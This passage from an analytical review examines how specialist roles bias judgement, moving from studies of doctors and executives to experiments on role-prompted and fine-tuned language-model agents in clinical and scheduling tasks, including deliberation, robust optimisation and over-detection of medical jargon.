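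The matching was also imperfect. After matching, 41 percent of the urologist-only group had tumors of the lowest grade, compared with 28 percent of the other group. But this can't explain the difference among low-risk patients, who all had low-grade tumors. Of these, 56 percent of those who saw a radiation oncologist had active treatment, compared with 13 percent of those who didn't.

Wallis and colleagues also found similar rates of cataract and gallbladder surgery in both groups, which is some evidence that the men who saw radiation oncologists didn't simply want more medical treatment of every kind. Men who saw both specialists on the same day had odds of active treatment 3.6 times those of men who saw only a urologist, compared with 5.0 times when the visits were on different days. Same-day visits leave less time to settle on radiation first and then seek out the specialist, so the smaller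 figure is consistent with selection explaining part of the gap. A single public insurer covers most care in Ontario, which rules out differences in patients' insurance as an explanation for that care. Fees could still have an effect, since doctors bill the insurer for their services.

A smaller American study has the same difficulty. In *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making*, Reamer, Yang and colleagues (2017) surveyed 160 men in the Detroit area and found that those who also saw a radiation oncologist had six times the odds of choosing radiation over surgery. They cite earlier work in which Sommers and colleagues concluded that patients' preferences and physicians' bias probably both contribute to this link.

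### Importance weights in rectal cancer

Recommendations are only indirect evidence of importance weights. Pieterse, Stiggelbout and colleagues (2007) measured the weights more directly in *Benefit from preoperative radiotherapy in rectal cancer treatment*. Radiation before rectal surgery makes the cancer less likely to return at the original site, but it raises the risk of incontinence and sexual dysfunction, and trials had found no gain in survival. The researchers asked about 60 Dutch cancer specialists to choose between combinations of outcomes, with no treatment named, and calculated from the choices how much weight each doctor gave to each outcome, out of a total of 100 percent.

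Radiation oncologists gave an average weight of 35 percent to preventing a local return of the cancer, which is the main benefit of their treatment. Surgeons gave it 28 percent and medical oncologists 24 percent. Surgeons gave more weight to sexual dysfunction than radiation oncologists did (20 percent versus 14 percent).

These differences had almost no effect on the decision. When the researchers asked directly how large a reduction in local recurrence would justify radiation, the averages were 4.7 percentage points for radiation oncologists, 5.0 for medical oncologists and 5.3 for surgeons, a difference well within chance. Pieterse and colleagues had expected the specialties to disagree, having seen them argue in team meetings. The specialists probably agreed because they all knew that a major trial had found a five-point benefit, and a national guideline already recommended the treatment.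 A shared standard like this may keep specialists' decisions similar even when they weigh the outcomes differently.

### Executives and their departments

Evidence from business is much less consistent. In 1958, Dearborn and Simon reported that executives who read the same business case tended to identify the main problem as one belonging to their own department. The study became a standard reference for the idea that people's jobs shape how they see an organization's problems.

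Walsh (1988), in *Selectivity and selective perception*, tested the idea again with fuller measures of managers' work histories and beliefs, and did not find the narrowness the earlier study suggested. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional Background as a Determinant of Executives' Selective Perception*, studied top executives in their own organizations. Experience in a particular function affected which changes the executives noticed in their organization's effectiveness, but not which changes they noticed in the outside environment.

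A replication by Beyer and colleagues traced the conflict between the 1958 and 1988 results to procedure. They also found that experience in an area was more often associated with noticing less than with noticing more, which they called "selective imperception". If they are right, the main risk from a specialist may be the problems missing from the report, and asking how important the specialist's own domain is would not reveal them.

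Studies of executives' broader strategy are no more consistent. Stimpert and Duhaime (2008), in *How Influential is Experience?*, found no association between top executives' careers and their beliefs about managing a diversified company. They also describe two earlier studies of similar samples of large firms, only one of which found that chief executives with financial, accounting or legal backgrounds were more likely to expand by buying other companies.

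One possible reason for the contrast with medicine is that a urologist and a radiation oncologist each deliver one of the options under discussion, whereas a sales executive asked to diagnose a company's problems isn't choosing between sales and production. Senior executives have also often worked in several departments. If this is right, the bias should be strongest when each specialist is attached to a particular option.

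### Disclosing the bias

Telling the decision-maker about a specialist's bias may not correct for it. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, found that patients gave a specialist's advice more weight when they were told of the bias. In models of cheap talk, by contrast, a listener who knows the bias corrects for it, at least on average.

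*When doctors admit bias patients are more likely trust them* (University of Utah Health, 2016) describes a study of recorded consultations between surgeons and 219 men with prostate cancer at four American veterans' hospitals. Of the 35 men who heard their surgeon admit to a bias toward operating, 71 percent chose surgery, compared with about 25 percent of the 184 who heard no such admission. The two groups had not differed significantly in their preference for surgery beforehand, but the surgeons decided when to disclose their bias, and may have done so more often when they already meant to recommend an operation.

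The researchers then ran a randomized experiment in which 447 men without prostate cancer watched an actor playing a surgeon describe surgery and radiation. Among those who heard the actor disclose a bias, 74 percent chose surgery, compared with 64 percent of those who didn't. The men did notice the disclosure, since 66 percent of the first group thought the surgeon was likely to be biased, compared with 40 percent of the second. In the study as a whole, disclosure increased trust, and University of Utah Health adds that it made surgeons seem more competent.

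The 10-point difference in the experiment is the better estimate of how disclosure affects a listener, because the much larger gap in the hospitals also reflects a change in the surgeons' behavior. They recommended surgery more strongly when they disclosed their bias. In an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Paradox of Disclosure* (2016), Sah suggests that they may have done so because they expected patients to discount their advice. This resembles the escalation in the cheap-talk model, except that the patients did not discount the advice. For a system of AI agents, the finding is a reason to test any warning label on a specialist's report before relying on the label.

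### Which human causes could apply to models

The doctors who chose treatments for themselves had no fee at stake and still favored their own specialty, so money may not be the main cause of the human bias. A language model has no fees to earn or career to protect, so if money and status did cause most of the bias, we would have little reason to expect it in a model unless its training rewarded it for getting its advice adopted.

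The effects of training and habit are more likely to carry over to AI models. Moore, O'Sullivan and Tannock suggest that doctors who train and practice around a single type of treatment may see too little of the alternatives, and that people recall evidence for their views more easily than evidence against them. Models learn from text that such specialists wrote, and a role prompt may bring out one specialty's habits of argument, as may have happened with the simulated neurologist described earlier. Training text may also contain many claims that surgeons like to operate, which could lead a model in that role to favor surgery more strongly than real surgeons do. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same kind of patient in both roles and comparing its recommendations with Delaney and colleagues' figures for real doctors.

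Expertise carries over less well to AI agents. A surgeon may favor surgery partly because of good results with past patients, which is relevant evidence if the surgeon has kept an honest count. A model that differs from other agents only in its role prompt has no such experience. A model fine-tuned on one department's records has something similar, but its training data also reflects how the department selected patients. If the records cover only men who had surgery, they can't show how those men would have done without it.

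Some biases in the text may not follow specialty. *A simple technique to identify key recruitment issues in randomised controlled trials* analyzed 26 pairs of appointments in which patients discussed joining a trial with a surgeon and an oncologist. Each specialist spent more time on their own treatment, but both tended to make surgery sound better. They called it the "gold standard" and said it "kills the cancer", while radiation had a "chance of killing the tumour". A model that learned this language could favor surgery even in the role of a radiation oncologist, and a comparison between roles would not detect this bias.

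## Experiments that give one model different specialist roles

Giving one model several specialist roles in turn shows how much a role description can affect its answers without any difference in training or experience. Boresta and colleagues came closest to measuring advocacy bias this way, because their agents all gave numerical weights to the same three criteria. In their simulated outpatient clinic, an intake agent represented patients, a provider agent represented physicians and a scheduler agent represented operations staff. Each agent rated the importance of patient waiting time, provider idle time and provider overtime from 1 to 9.

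### Three roles in one clinic

The researchers wrote ten descriptions of a clinic session, with details such as the time, the number of patients still to see and the average wait. They also made two altered versions of each. One added 25 to 40 minutes to the average wait, and the other set the time up to two hours later and added 35 to 55 minutes of projected overtime. In a fourth condition, the agents saw only their role and the criteria. Each agent answered 20 times for every description and condition.

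The role differentiation score compares the weight an agent gives its own criterion with the average weight the other two agents give it:

$$RD_e = \lambda_{e,c(e)} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{e' \neq e} \lambda_{e',c(e)}$$

Here $\lambda_{e,c}$ is agent $e$'s rating of criterion $c$ as a share of all its ratings, and $c(e)$ is the criterion that goes with its role: waiting for intake, overtime for the provider and idle time for the scheduler. Suppose the agents give these made-up ratings, with the resulting weights in parentheses:

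| | Waiting | Idle time | Overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | 8 (0.40) | 5 (0.25) | 7 (0.35) |
| Provider agent | 6 (0.30) | 5 (0.25) | 9 (0.45) |
| Scheduler agent | 6 (0.30) | 7 (0.35) | 7 (0.35) |

The intake agent gives waiting a weight of 0.40, while the other two give it 0.30, so the intake agent's score is 0.10. The other agents' scores are also 0.10.

If the three criteria cover the whole decision, these scores also determine the total advocacy bias. Each agent's weight on its own criterion exceeds the three-agent average for that criterion by two thirds of the agent's score. Because the three averages add up to 1, the agents' weights on their own criteria add up to 1 plus the total bias, which is two thirds of the sum of the scores. In the example, the total bias is 0.20, and the weights (0.40, 0.45 and 0.35) add up to 1.20.

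In the actual experiment, every role had a clearly positive score in every condition before the agents conferred. With the unaltered descriptions, the scores were 0.087, 0.094 and 0.078, so the three agents together claimed about 117 percent of the decision. The total was 124 percent when they had no description of the clinic and 107 percent when the description showed heavy overtime.

Roles therefore mattered most when the agents had no facts to go on. This resembles the Canadian survey on radiation after prostate surgery, where doctors' specialties had the most influence when the laboratory findings were ambiguous. But the rating scale may explain part of the drop in the effect of roles under heavy overtime. The intake and scheduler agents raised their overtime ratings by almost 3 points, while the provider agent raised its rating by only 1.7, probably because it had started closer to the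 maximum of 9.

The prompts also came close to telling the agents what to favor. They told the provider agent to focus on "limiting work that extends beyond the scheduled end of the session" and the scheduler agent on "reducing unused appointment gaps", so the experiment can't show whether "you are a physician" alone would have had the same effect. The experiment also used only one small model. The correct weights aren't known, so the total of 117 percent doesn't show which agents overclaimed.

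### What happened when the agents conferred

The researchers next compared three ways of revising the ratings over three rounds. In numerical deliberation, the agents saw one another's ratings and gave new ones. In argumentative deliberation, they also wrote a one-sentence reason and a one-sentence objection to another agent. In mechanical averaging, a formula moved each rating 35 percent of the way toward the group's average in each round, without using the model. The researchers told the deliberating agents to stay faithful to their roles and not to "move merely to create consensus".

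The role differentiation scores before and after were as follows:

| Condition | Agent | Before | Numerical | Argumentative | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Intake | 0.087 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| | Provider | 0.094 | −0.039 | −0.019 | 0.026 |
| | Scheduler | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| No description | Intake | 0.142 | −0.030 | −0.024 | 0.039 |
| | Provider | 0.127 | −0.015 | −0.010 | 0.035 |
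| | Scheduler | 0.087 | −0.031 | −0.022 | 0.024 |
| Long waits | Intake | 0.073 | −0.016 | −0.021 | 0.020 |
| | Provider | 0.091 | −0.026 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| | Scheduler | 0.094 | 0.042 | −0.002 | 0.026 |
| Heavy overtime | Intake | 0.053 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| | Provider | 0.019 | −0.031 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| | Scheduler | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

Deliberation often reversed the differences between agents, which averaging can only shrink. After the numerical version, only three of the twelve scores were clearly positive and six were clearly negative. The provider agent gave overtime less weight than the other agents did in all four conditions, despite its instructions. After the argumentative version, one score was clearly positive, three were clearly negative and the rest were too close to zero to determine their sign.

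After deliberation, the agents' combined claims with the unaltered descriptions fell from 117 percent of the decision to 103 percent or less. This is not clear evidence that deliberation cured advocacy bias, because the agents also became less responsive to the clinic's condition. The longer displayed wait raised their ratings of waiting by an average of 0.59 points before deliberation, but by only 0.29 points afterwards in the numerical version and 0.19 in the argumentative one. The response to heavy overtime fell from 2.5 points to 1.0 and 1.3, respectively.

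One possible reason, based on the written arguments, is that the agents focused more on each other than on the average wait, which the researchers had changed. In the second and third rounds, 96 percent of valid answers cited another agent's argument. But in the long-waits condition, only 9 percent of valid answers listed the average wait among the facts the agent had used.

The agents also did not reach agreement. Under heavy overtime, the spread of their weights roughly doubled during deliberation, even though most of the differences between roles shrank. Their disagreement no longer followed their roles, so a developer who checked only the role differentiation score could mistake this for consensus.

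### From weights to schedules

To test whether different weights would change the schedule, Boresta and colleagues used them to schedule seven patients in a five-hour session. With the average weights from before deliberation, the program produced schedules with 72 or 86 minutes of total patient waiting, little or no idle time and no overtime. After either kind of deliberation, the new weights produced a different schedule in every condition. For the unaltered descriptions, waiting fell from 86 minutes to 23, while idle time rose from zero to 25 minutes and overtime from zero to 16. Mechanical averaging changed none of the four schedules because it leaves the group's average ratings unchanged.

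Deliberation had therefore removed the role differences and moved the whole group toward shorter waits. Perhaps the model favors patients by default and the agents drifted back to that view. The researchers cite earlier work in which role-playing agents drifted toward their model's default positions, but their experiment has no agent without a role for comparison. The new weights may instead be better, though the agents' weaker response to the facts counts against this. A drop in role differences doesn't show that the recommendation has become less biased, because the agents may have come to share a bias.

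The researchers also tried robust optimization, which picks the schedule with the best worst-case score across a range of plausible weights, rather than relying on a single set. For each criterion, the range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the agents' weights.

This method produced a different schedule from the average weights in 10 of 16 comparisons, including all four that used pre-deliberation weights. For the unaltered descriptions, it replaced the schedule that had 86 minutes of waiting with one that had 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime. The new schedule scores 8 percent worse under the average weights, but its worst score is 6 percent better.

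After argumentative deliberation under heavy overtime, overtime had the largest average weight. Robust optimization still picked a schedule with 16 minutes of overtime instead of 6, because that schedule cut waiting from 50 minutes to 23 and so protected against the possibility that waiting deserved much more weight.

Robust optimization is useful when one of the agents may be right but the aggregator doesn't know which one. It doesn't help with a bias that all the agents share, because the range comes entirely from their reports. An agent may also gain influence by exaggerating. If the intake agent raises the top of the range for waiting, schedules with long waits get a worse worst-case score, and the method is more likely to reject them.

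### Choices instead of ratings

The companion experiment on emergency departments asked agents to make choices, which matters because people's stated priorities often differ from the ones they act on. Agents with patient, physician and operations roles chose between two plans at a time, each with an average waiting time and a number of weekly opening hours for a minor injuries unit. The researchers presented each pair in both orders.

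The order in which the two plans were presented affected the agents' choices more than almost anything else. Agents using a 9-billion-parameter model chose the same plan in both orders for only 19 to 26 percent of the test pairs. A rule that always predicted they would choose the first plan was right about 86 to 90 percent of the time. With a 27-billion-parameter model, agents chose the same plan in both orders for 35 percent of pairs in the patient role, 29 percent in the physician role and 61 percent in the operations role.

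The larger model's choices implied a weight on waiting of 0.75 for the patient role, 0.72 for the physician and 0.64 for operations. This order is expected, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the roles may not differ. In this study, roles clearly affected what agents said was important, but the results do not establish that roles affected their choices. Any test of roles that relies on choices should reverse the order of the options, because researchers could otherwise mistake a tendency to pick the first option for an effect of the role.

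### One child's record, several specialties

The clinic prompts told each agent what to care about, so each had an obvious reason to favor its own criteria. In a more complicated case, Moore and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents the same record of a simulated child and asked them whether an infection could have triggered the child's sudden obsessive-compulsive symptoms.

The rheumatologist agent found this plausible, because infections can trigger other inflammatory conditions such as arthritis. The psychiatrist agent treated the case as an abrupt obsessive-compulsive disorder of unknown cause and planned the standard treatment. The pediatrician agent was skeptical and tended to defer to specialists. The neurologist agent was skeptical too, arguing that infections are too common for a preceding one to prove causation and that a sudden onset isn't enough to define a new neurological syndrome.

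The neurologist agent was therefore arguing against a diagnosis that would have made the child's illness more of a neurological matter. An agent given a specialist role can evidently adopt that profession's skepticism as well as its enthusiasms, so the role does not necessarily lead it to overstate the importance of its own field. The rheumatologist agent's view fits the usual idea of advocacy better, since the proposed mechanism involves the immune system.

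The psychiatrist agent treated the strep test as a pediatrician's job, but the pediatrician agent's instructions cited guidance against testing a child without a sore throat. A panel of the two could therefore have skipped the test and missed the evidence, even if neither agent exaggerated anything.

To measure how one specialist influenced another, the researchers ran the case with the neurologist, psychiatrist and rheumatologist in all six possible orders, three times each. Each run had 16 visits. The pediatrician agent saw the child first, between specialists, and last. After each visit, the researchers scored the agent's belief in an infectious cause from 0 to 10.

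The pediatrician agent's belief generally rose as the visits went on, but only visits to the rheumatologist agent produced a significant increase. After two of the three specialist agents had seen the child, the pediatrician agent's belief was significantly lower if the rheumatologist agent was not one of them. The order of visits also affected the specialist agents. The rheumatologist agent believed more strongly in an infectious cause when the neurologist agent had seen the child first than when the psychiatrist agent had.

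These results don't isolate the effect of persuasion, because the agents shared a medical record. When a specialist requested a test, the next agent to see the child could read the result, so changing the order of the specialists could also change the evidence they saw. Three runs per order is also few for a model whose answers vary from run to run.

The role descriptions also did more than name a specialty. The pediatrician agent's instructions described it as "cautious about overdiagnosis" and summarized a study that had found no link between strep and tics, adding the comment "Reinforces your caution". At least some of the agent's skepticism therefore came from the researchers' wording rather than from what the model associates with pediatricians.

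The pediatrician agent answered differently when the question wording changed, as described earlier. Asked for a list of diagnoses, it had settled by the second visit on a syndrome that infections can trigger. But when asked directly for its stance on that diagnosis, it was still skeptical at the tenth visit and had only become neutral by the fifteenth. The role seems to have made the model less willing to endorse the diagnosis, though still able to name it.

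### Emergency roles and routine patients

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical language models in different roles on cases that had reference answers. One sentence in the prompt told the model that it was an emergency department physician, an emergency department nurse or a helpful assistant, or the sentence was left out. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. The models had to decide whether each patient should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The cases included 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or a temporary loss of blood flow to the brain, and 201 routine cases.

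Across models, the emergency roles raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on the routine cases. Calibration also improved on the emergency cases and worsened on the routine ones. Not every model's change was statistically significant.

If the roles had given the models better medical judgment, accuracy should have improved for both groups. The pattern looks more like a change in how readily the models send people to emergency care. Suppose a patient has a probability $p$ of needing it, that missing an emergency does harm $M$, and that an unnecessary emergency visit costs $F$. Emergency care is the better choice when $pM > (1-p)F$, which is the same as

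$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If missing an emergency is four times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold for recommending emergency care is a 20 percent chance that the patient needs it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. Two agents can therefore agree that a patient has a 30 percent chance of needing emergency care and still give opposite advice. A role that makes missed emergencies seem worse will improve advice in a group with many emergencies and worsen it in a group with few.

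The models chose emergency care more often in medical roles than in the comparison conditions, by up to 21 percentage points. This fits the explanation that each role shifts the answer toward its own kind of medicine, though it doesn't rule out some improvement in medical reasoning on the stroke cases. The study didn't include a family doctor role. If that role had lowered the rate of emergency referrals, the evidence for this explanation would have been stronger.

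Adjusting a role's personality did not reliably correct the tendency, so a developer can't assume that an adjective will push a model in the intended direction. Abdullahi and colleagues told some of the physician agents to be bold and others to be cautious. With one model, the cautious physician chose emergency care for 72 percent of patients and the bold one for 69 percent. With another, the bold physician chose it more often, for 87 percent of patients compared with 85 percent for the cautious one.

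### Labels and influence

A role label may also affect how other agents treat a report. Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, studied this with labels for gender and race, so their results aren't evidence about professions. But they controlled for the quality of the arguments, which the other studies didn't, by writing the agents' opening answers in advance and then swapping the labels. Any difference in the outcome therefore came from the labels.

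One study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on graduate-level science questions and on debatable claims. The study defined trustworthiness as how often an agent without a label adopted a labeled agent's view, and insistence as how often a labeled agent kept its own view. Trustworthiness varied by an average of 6.7 percentage points between the most and least trusted labels, and insistence varied by 4.7 points. Agents labeled as men or as white tended to be less persuasive.

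Agents also deferred more to others with the same label in 11 of the 12 combinations of task, model and type of label. For instance, when Gemini agents with racial labels debated claims, they deferred to an agent with the same label 46.0 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent across all pairs. The differences persisted when Li and colleagues added more agents and more rounds of discussion.

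If professional labels work similarly, two security agents might reinforce each other only because they share a title. This is a guess, but an experimenter could test it with the same swap, exchanging the security and performance agents' labels while leaving their written reports unchanged, and checking whether the recommendation changes.

### When the role makes no difference

Several studies have found that role labels have almost no effect on accuracy. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on three sets of medical exam questions, assigning them seven medical roles, from medical student to surgeon. Accuracy generally differed by less than 2 percentage points across these roles, a prompt with no role, and a prompt with an irrelevant sentence.

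Giving the model a more senior role didn't reliably improve its accuracy either, which suggests that the label doesn't add expertise. On one exam, GPT-4o answered 80.2 percent of questions correctly in the role of a medical student and 78.2 percent in the role of an expert doctor.

The researchers also checked whether three of the models have internal components specific to each role. In four layers, they switched off the 5 percent of units whose activity changed most when the model received a role, then repeated the exam. In the largest of these models, accuracy on one exam fell by 4.6 to 6.0 points in the three roles they report. Switching off the units selected for one role lowered accuracy about as much when the model was playing another. They conclude that roles mainly change the model's style of language.

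Exam questions can't fully support that conclusion. Priorities matter little when a question has one correct answer, so a role could strongly affect how a model weighs pain against survival without changing its exam score. Most of the roles also differed in seniority or nationality instead of specialty, so the study is a weak test of whether a model would recommend different treatments as a surgeon than as an internist.

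*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compared role labels with guidance on how to do the task. GPT-4o-mini did data analysis tasks with no role or as a data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer. On one classification task, all five versions scored 41.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false identifications. Given a procedure written with expert guidance, the version without a role scored 96 and the other four scored 100.

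They also gave the model a tool that described the data. On a task where the difficulty was understanding the data, the model's score without an assigned role rose from 37.3 to 62.0. On another task it fell from 35.0 to 25.6, apparently because the tool drew attention to features of the data that the model couldn't use. Access to a procedure or to evidence can matter far more for a specialist agent than its role title, but it doesn't guarantee better advice.

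Some studies found that expert roles make factual answers worse. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every version of an expert role reduced accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam, and the shortest role description reduced it least. On open-ended tasks, expert roles improved results in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information, but worsened them in coding, mathematics and the humanities.

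The effect of expert roles also depends on the domain. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* found that they slightly improved average ratings for medical and psychological questions (4.46 versus 4.39 in medicine), while answers without a role scored best in finance, law, science and technology. In all six domains, roles made answers deeper but less clear. Longer, more technical answers could seem more authoritative to an aggregator without being more accurate.

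### Changing priorities without adding knowledge

These findings are compatible if a role mostly changes how a model weighs facts it already has. In the earlier app example, shipping is 10 points better than holding on ease of use, 4 points worse on security and 1 point worse on speed. An agent with weights $w$ compares the options by calculating

$$V = 10w_{\text{ease}} - 4w_{\text{security}} - w_{\text{speed}}$$

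and recommends shipping if the result is positive. The usability agent's weights were 0.32, 0.44 and 0.24, which give 1.2. The security agent's were 0.14, 0.62 and 0.24, which give −1.3. The two agents give opposite recommendations while agreeing on every fact, and they would get identical scores on a test of whether the login page limits password attempts.

Developers sometimes set such priorities explicitly. *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (2025) describes a simulated panel of cancer specialists whose oncologist agent has instructions to base 35 percent of its decision on the tumor's stage, 25 percent on its tissue type and only 15 percent on the patient's general condition. The agent's formula for comparing treatments gives 60 percent of the weight to efficacy and 10 percent to low toxicity. If that agent undervalues side effects, a developer can find the cause in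 these weights and change them. When a role prompt only names a profession, the weights are implicit, and a developer has to run experiments like the clinic study to find out what they are.

A role can also fail to bring out knowledge that the job requires. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes an agent in an internal medicine role that had to judge whether a tumor in an image was bloody. It based its answer on the specimen looking "reddish" and "moist", which anyone could have observed, and didn't assess signs of bleeding or the blood supply. An aggregator that gave this answer extra weight because of the agent's physician role would be relying on expertise the agent hadn't used.

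A tester can separate these effects by asking each agent factual questions with known answers about a case, then asking it to rate the importance of different concerns in the same case. The answers would show whether the role improves the agent's knowledge, and the ratings would show whether it changes the agent's priorities. If the security agent is no better at finding flaws than an agent without a role, but gives security much more weight, there is little reason for the aggregator to accept the extra weight.

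## Fine-tuned specialists and mixture-of-experts components

A role prompt affects a model only while the prompt is in use, but fine-tuning can leave a bias toward the domain even when nobody assigns the model a role. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, looked for this bias by comparing the general version of Llama 3.1, a language model that anyone can download, with UltraMedical, a version trained further on medical text.

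### Over-detection of medical jargon

Both models read extracts from patients' health records. In a definition task, they chose the meaning of a medical term from five options. In a jargon test, they decided whether a term in the extract was specialized and one that a layperson would probably not understand. The researchers labeled half of the 2,990 terms in this test as jargon.

The general model chose the right definition 76.1 percent of the time and the specialist 74.1 percent, a difference that could be chance. On the jargon test, where guessing would score 50 percent, the general model scored 58.8 and the specialist 53.1. The errors that only one model made were very lopsided:

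| | Only the specialist was wrong | Only the general model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Called an ordinary term jargon | 367 | 1 |
| Missed a jargon term | 1 | 196 |

The models disagreed on 565 terms, and the specialist called 563 of them jargon. It was right about 196 of those, or 35 percent. Its correct calls included "dressings" (wound coverings), which the general model appears to have taken in its everyday sense. Its false positives included "elevated" and "vaccination".

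The specialist was also more confident than the general model when it was wrong. Its margin between the two answers averaged 3.04 on the terms that only it got wrong, compared with 1.64 for the general model on the terms that only the general model got wrong. These margins are differences in the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, so 3.04 corresponds to a probability of about 95 percent and 1.64 to about 84 percent. In both tasks, when the specialist's confidence was high, its accuracy was well below that confidence.

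The prompt told both models they were clinical assistants, but that can't explain the difference, because removing that sentence barely changed their scores on the jargon test (58.0 and 53.2 without it).

The labels are a weaker part of the study. All the terms, including those labeled ordinary, came from a list that medical experts had marked as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun relabeled a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close enough to a nonmedical definition in Wiktionary. The specialist may therefore have been marked wrong for correct answers on some borderline terms, which leaves its true error rate unclear, although the direction of its tilt is clear.

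Over-detection also differs somewhat from advocacy bias. A model that calls "vaccination" jargon has misjudged which words are technical, not how much medicine should count in a decision. But over-detection can inflate a domain's importance if the aggregator counts findings. For example, a security agent might report nine problems, of which three are real, while a performance agent reports three, all real. An aggregator that weights each domain by its number of findings would give security 75 percent of the weight, rather than the 50 percent it would get if only real problems counted.

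### The components behind the tilt

Keng and Sun then examined which parts of the models produced these answers. Each model has 1,024 attention heads, which bring in information from other words in the text, and 32 larger blocks that process the result. The score of an answer $a$ is approximately a sum of what these 1,056 components contribute:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{1056} w_j\, s_j(a)$$

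Here $s_j(a)$ is the direct contribution of component $j$, and every weight $w_j$ normally equals 1. The researchers measured how accurate each component would be if its contribution alone decided the answer, and ranked the components in each model.

The rankings were similar, agreeing at 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for jargon on a scale where 1 means identical order and the top ranks count most. This suggests that medical training mostly strengthened components the general model already had instead of building new ones. The evidence is stronger for definitions, where the same four components led both rankings, than for jargon, where the two top fives shared no components. The method also misses any effect a component has by changing the input to another.

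If some components are too strong, reducing their weights should help. Keng and Sun used 1,200 labeled examples to relearn the weights $w_j$ and left the rest of the specialist unchanged. Two components that had pushed strongly toward "jargon" ended up with weights close to zero. The new weights corrected 270 false positives but introduced 146 new misses, and accuracy rose from 53.1 to 56.1 percent.

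Reweighting removed only about half of the gap with the general model, which had scored 58.8, though the paper describes the gap as closed. The same procedure lowered the general model's score to 57.8. This fits with the specialist having a bias in one direction that the procedure corrected, but a one-point drop could be chance.

Reweighting has two drawbacks as a remedy for advocacy bias. The components it switched off were also among the best at choosing definitions, so a developer would probably need separate weights for each task. It also requires examples with known answers, which developers rarely have for questions about how important a domain is.

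The comparison covers a single pair of models, and UltraMedical's training differed in more than subject matter. Keng and Sun tried to train a better-controlled medical version, but the results weren't reliable enough to use. Their study therefore shows that a medical model can have this tilt, but it doesn't show that medical training generally causes it.

### A tilt toward medicine or toward one specialty

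Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, found little sign that fine-tuning a model on one medical specialty, such as cardiology, makes it favor that specialty over others. They fine-tuned eight models on exam questions from six specialties, one specialty at a time, and tested each resulting model on all six.

With Llama 3.1, the best score in five of the six specialties came from a version trained on a different specialty. On cardiology questions, the untuned model scored 64.0 percent, the version trained on cardiology 69.3 percent, and the version trained on neurology 69.9 percent. The last two scores differ by about half a question on an 80-question test, so neurology training isn't necessarily better for cardiology. But training on the matching specialty gave no reliable advantage over training on a different one.

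The researchers also measured the probability the models assigned to each specialty's terms in the test questions. In Llama 3.1, training on any one specialty raised the probability of terms from all six. In Mistral, another downloadable model, training raised the typical probability of terms from the specialty trained on by about 9 percent on average, and of terms from the other five by about 10 percent. The probability fell slightly in three of the 36 pairings of training specialty and term specialty. Training on social science questions instead lowered the probability of medical terms from every specialty, so extra training alone doesn't explain the rise.

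A model fine-tuned this way may therefore lean toward medicine without leaning toward its own specialty. Comparing six such models only with each other would probably miss this shared tilt, so a tester should also compare them with the untuned model. None of this measures importance directly, since a model can assign a higher probability to the word "arrhythmia" without treating arrhythmia as more important.

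Keng and Sun found that some sensitivity to technical language exists before any medical training. Two components of the general Llama model identified jargon in materials science abstracts with 77 and 74 percent accuracy, about as well as the whole model. Fine-tuning could strengthen this general response to technical text, but the connection is speculative because these weren't the two components that reweighting had switched off.

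### Confident wording after medical training

An overconfident tone could give a specialist too much influence even without over-detection. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, gave 200 real patients' questions to three medical models and three general ones. Three other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5 for several kinds of risky language, including definite medical claims without hedging.

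Two of the three medical models scored higher for unhedged claims than their general counterparts, BioMistral by 0.20 points and OpenBioLLM by 0.26. Med42 scored 0.09 lower, which could be chance. Doshi suggests that the type of training matters. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM were pretrained further on biomedical text, while Med42 was trained on clinical instructions and answers. In one example, a patient asked whether a gel would have worked if the problem had been bacterial vaginosis. BioMistral replied that the gel was not recommended for genital warts, which the patient had not mentioned, and then repeated the claim.

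Only the BioMistral result is from a clean comparison, because OpenBioLLM's counterpart was a smaller model from another family. The judges also agreed poorly on which claims were overconfident (0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). They flagged unhedged claims whether or not they were true, so the scores measure tone. Keng and Sun's comparison of confidence with accuracy is better evidence of miscalibration.

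The medical models exaggerated only some things. BioMistral was less likely than its general counterpart to recommend how urgently to seek care, and both it and OpenBioLLM scored lower for risky mentions of dangerous drugs. A specialist can sound more confident while making fewer alarming statements, so an aggregator that checks only for such statements could miss the increase in confidence.

### Fine-tuned specialists in a group

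*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of fine-tuning and role labels on a group. In its simulation, CoevolveSim, 48 agents judged whether statements about drugs, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma", were correct. Each agent then saw how many of its neighbors in a network agreed, disagreed or were unsure, along with the neighbors' role labels, and judged again. The agents repeated this step for ten rounds.

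The researchers ran the simulation 2,560 times, using 20 statements, 32 networks and four kinds of group:

- the general Llama 3.1 model with the same label for every agent;
- the general model with random labels, such as chemist or mathematician;
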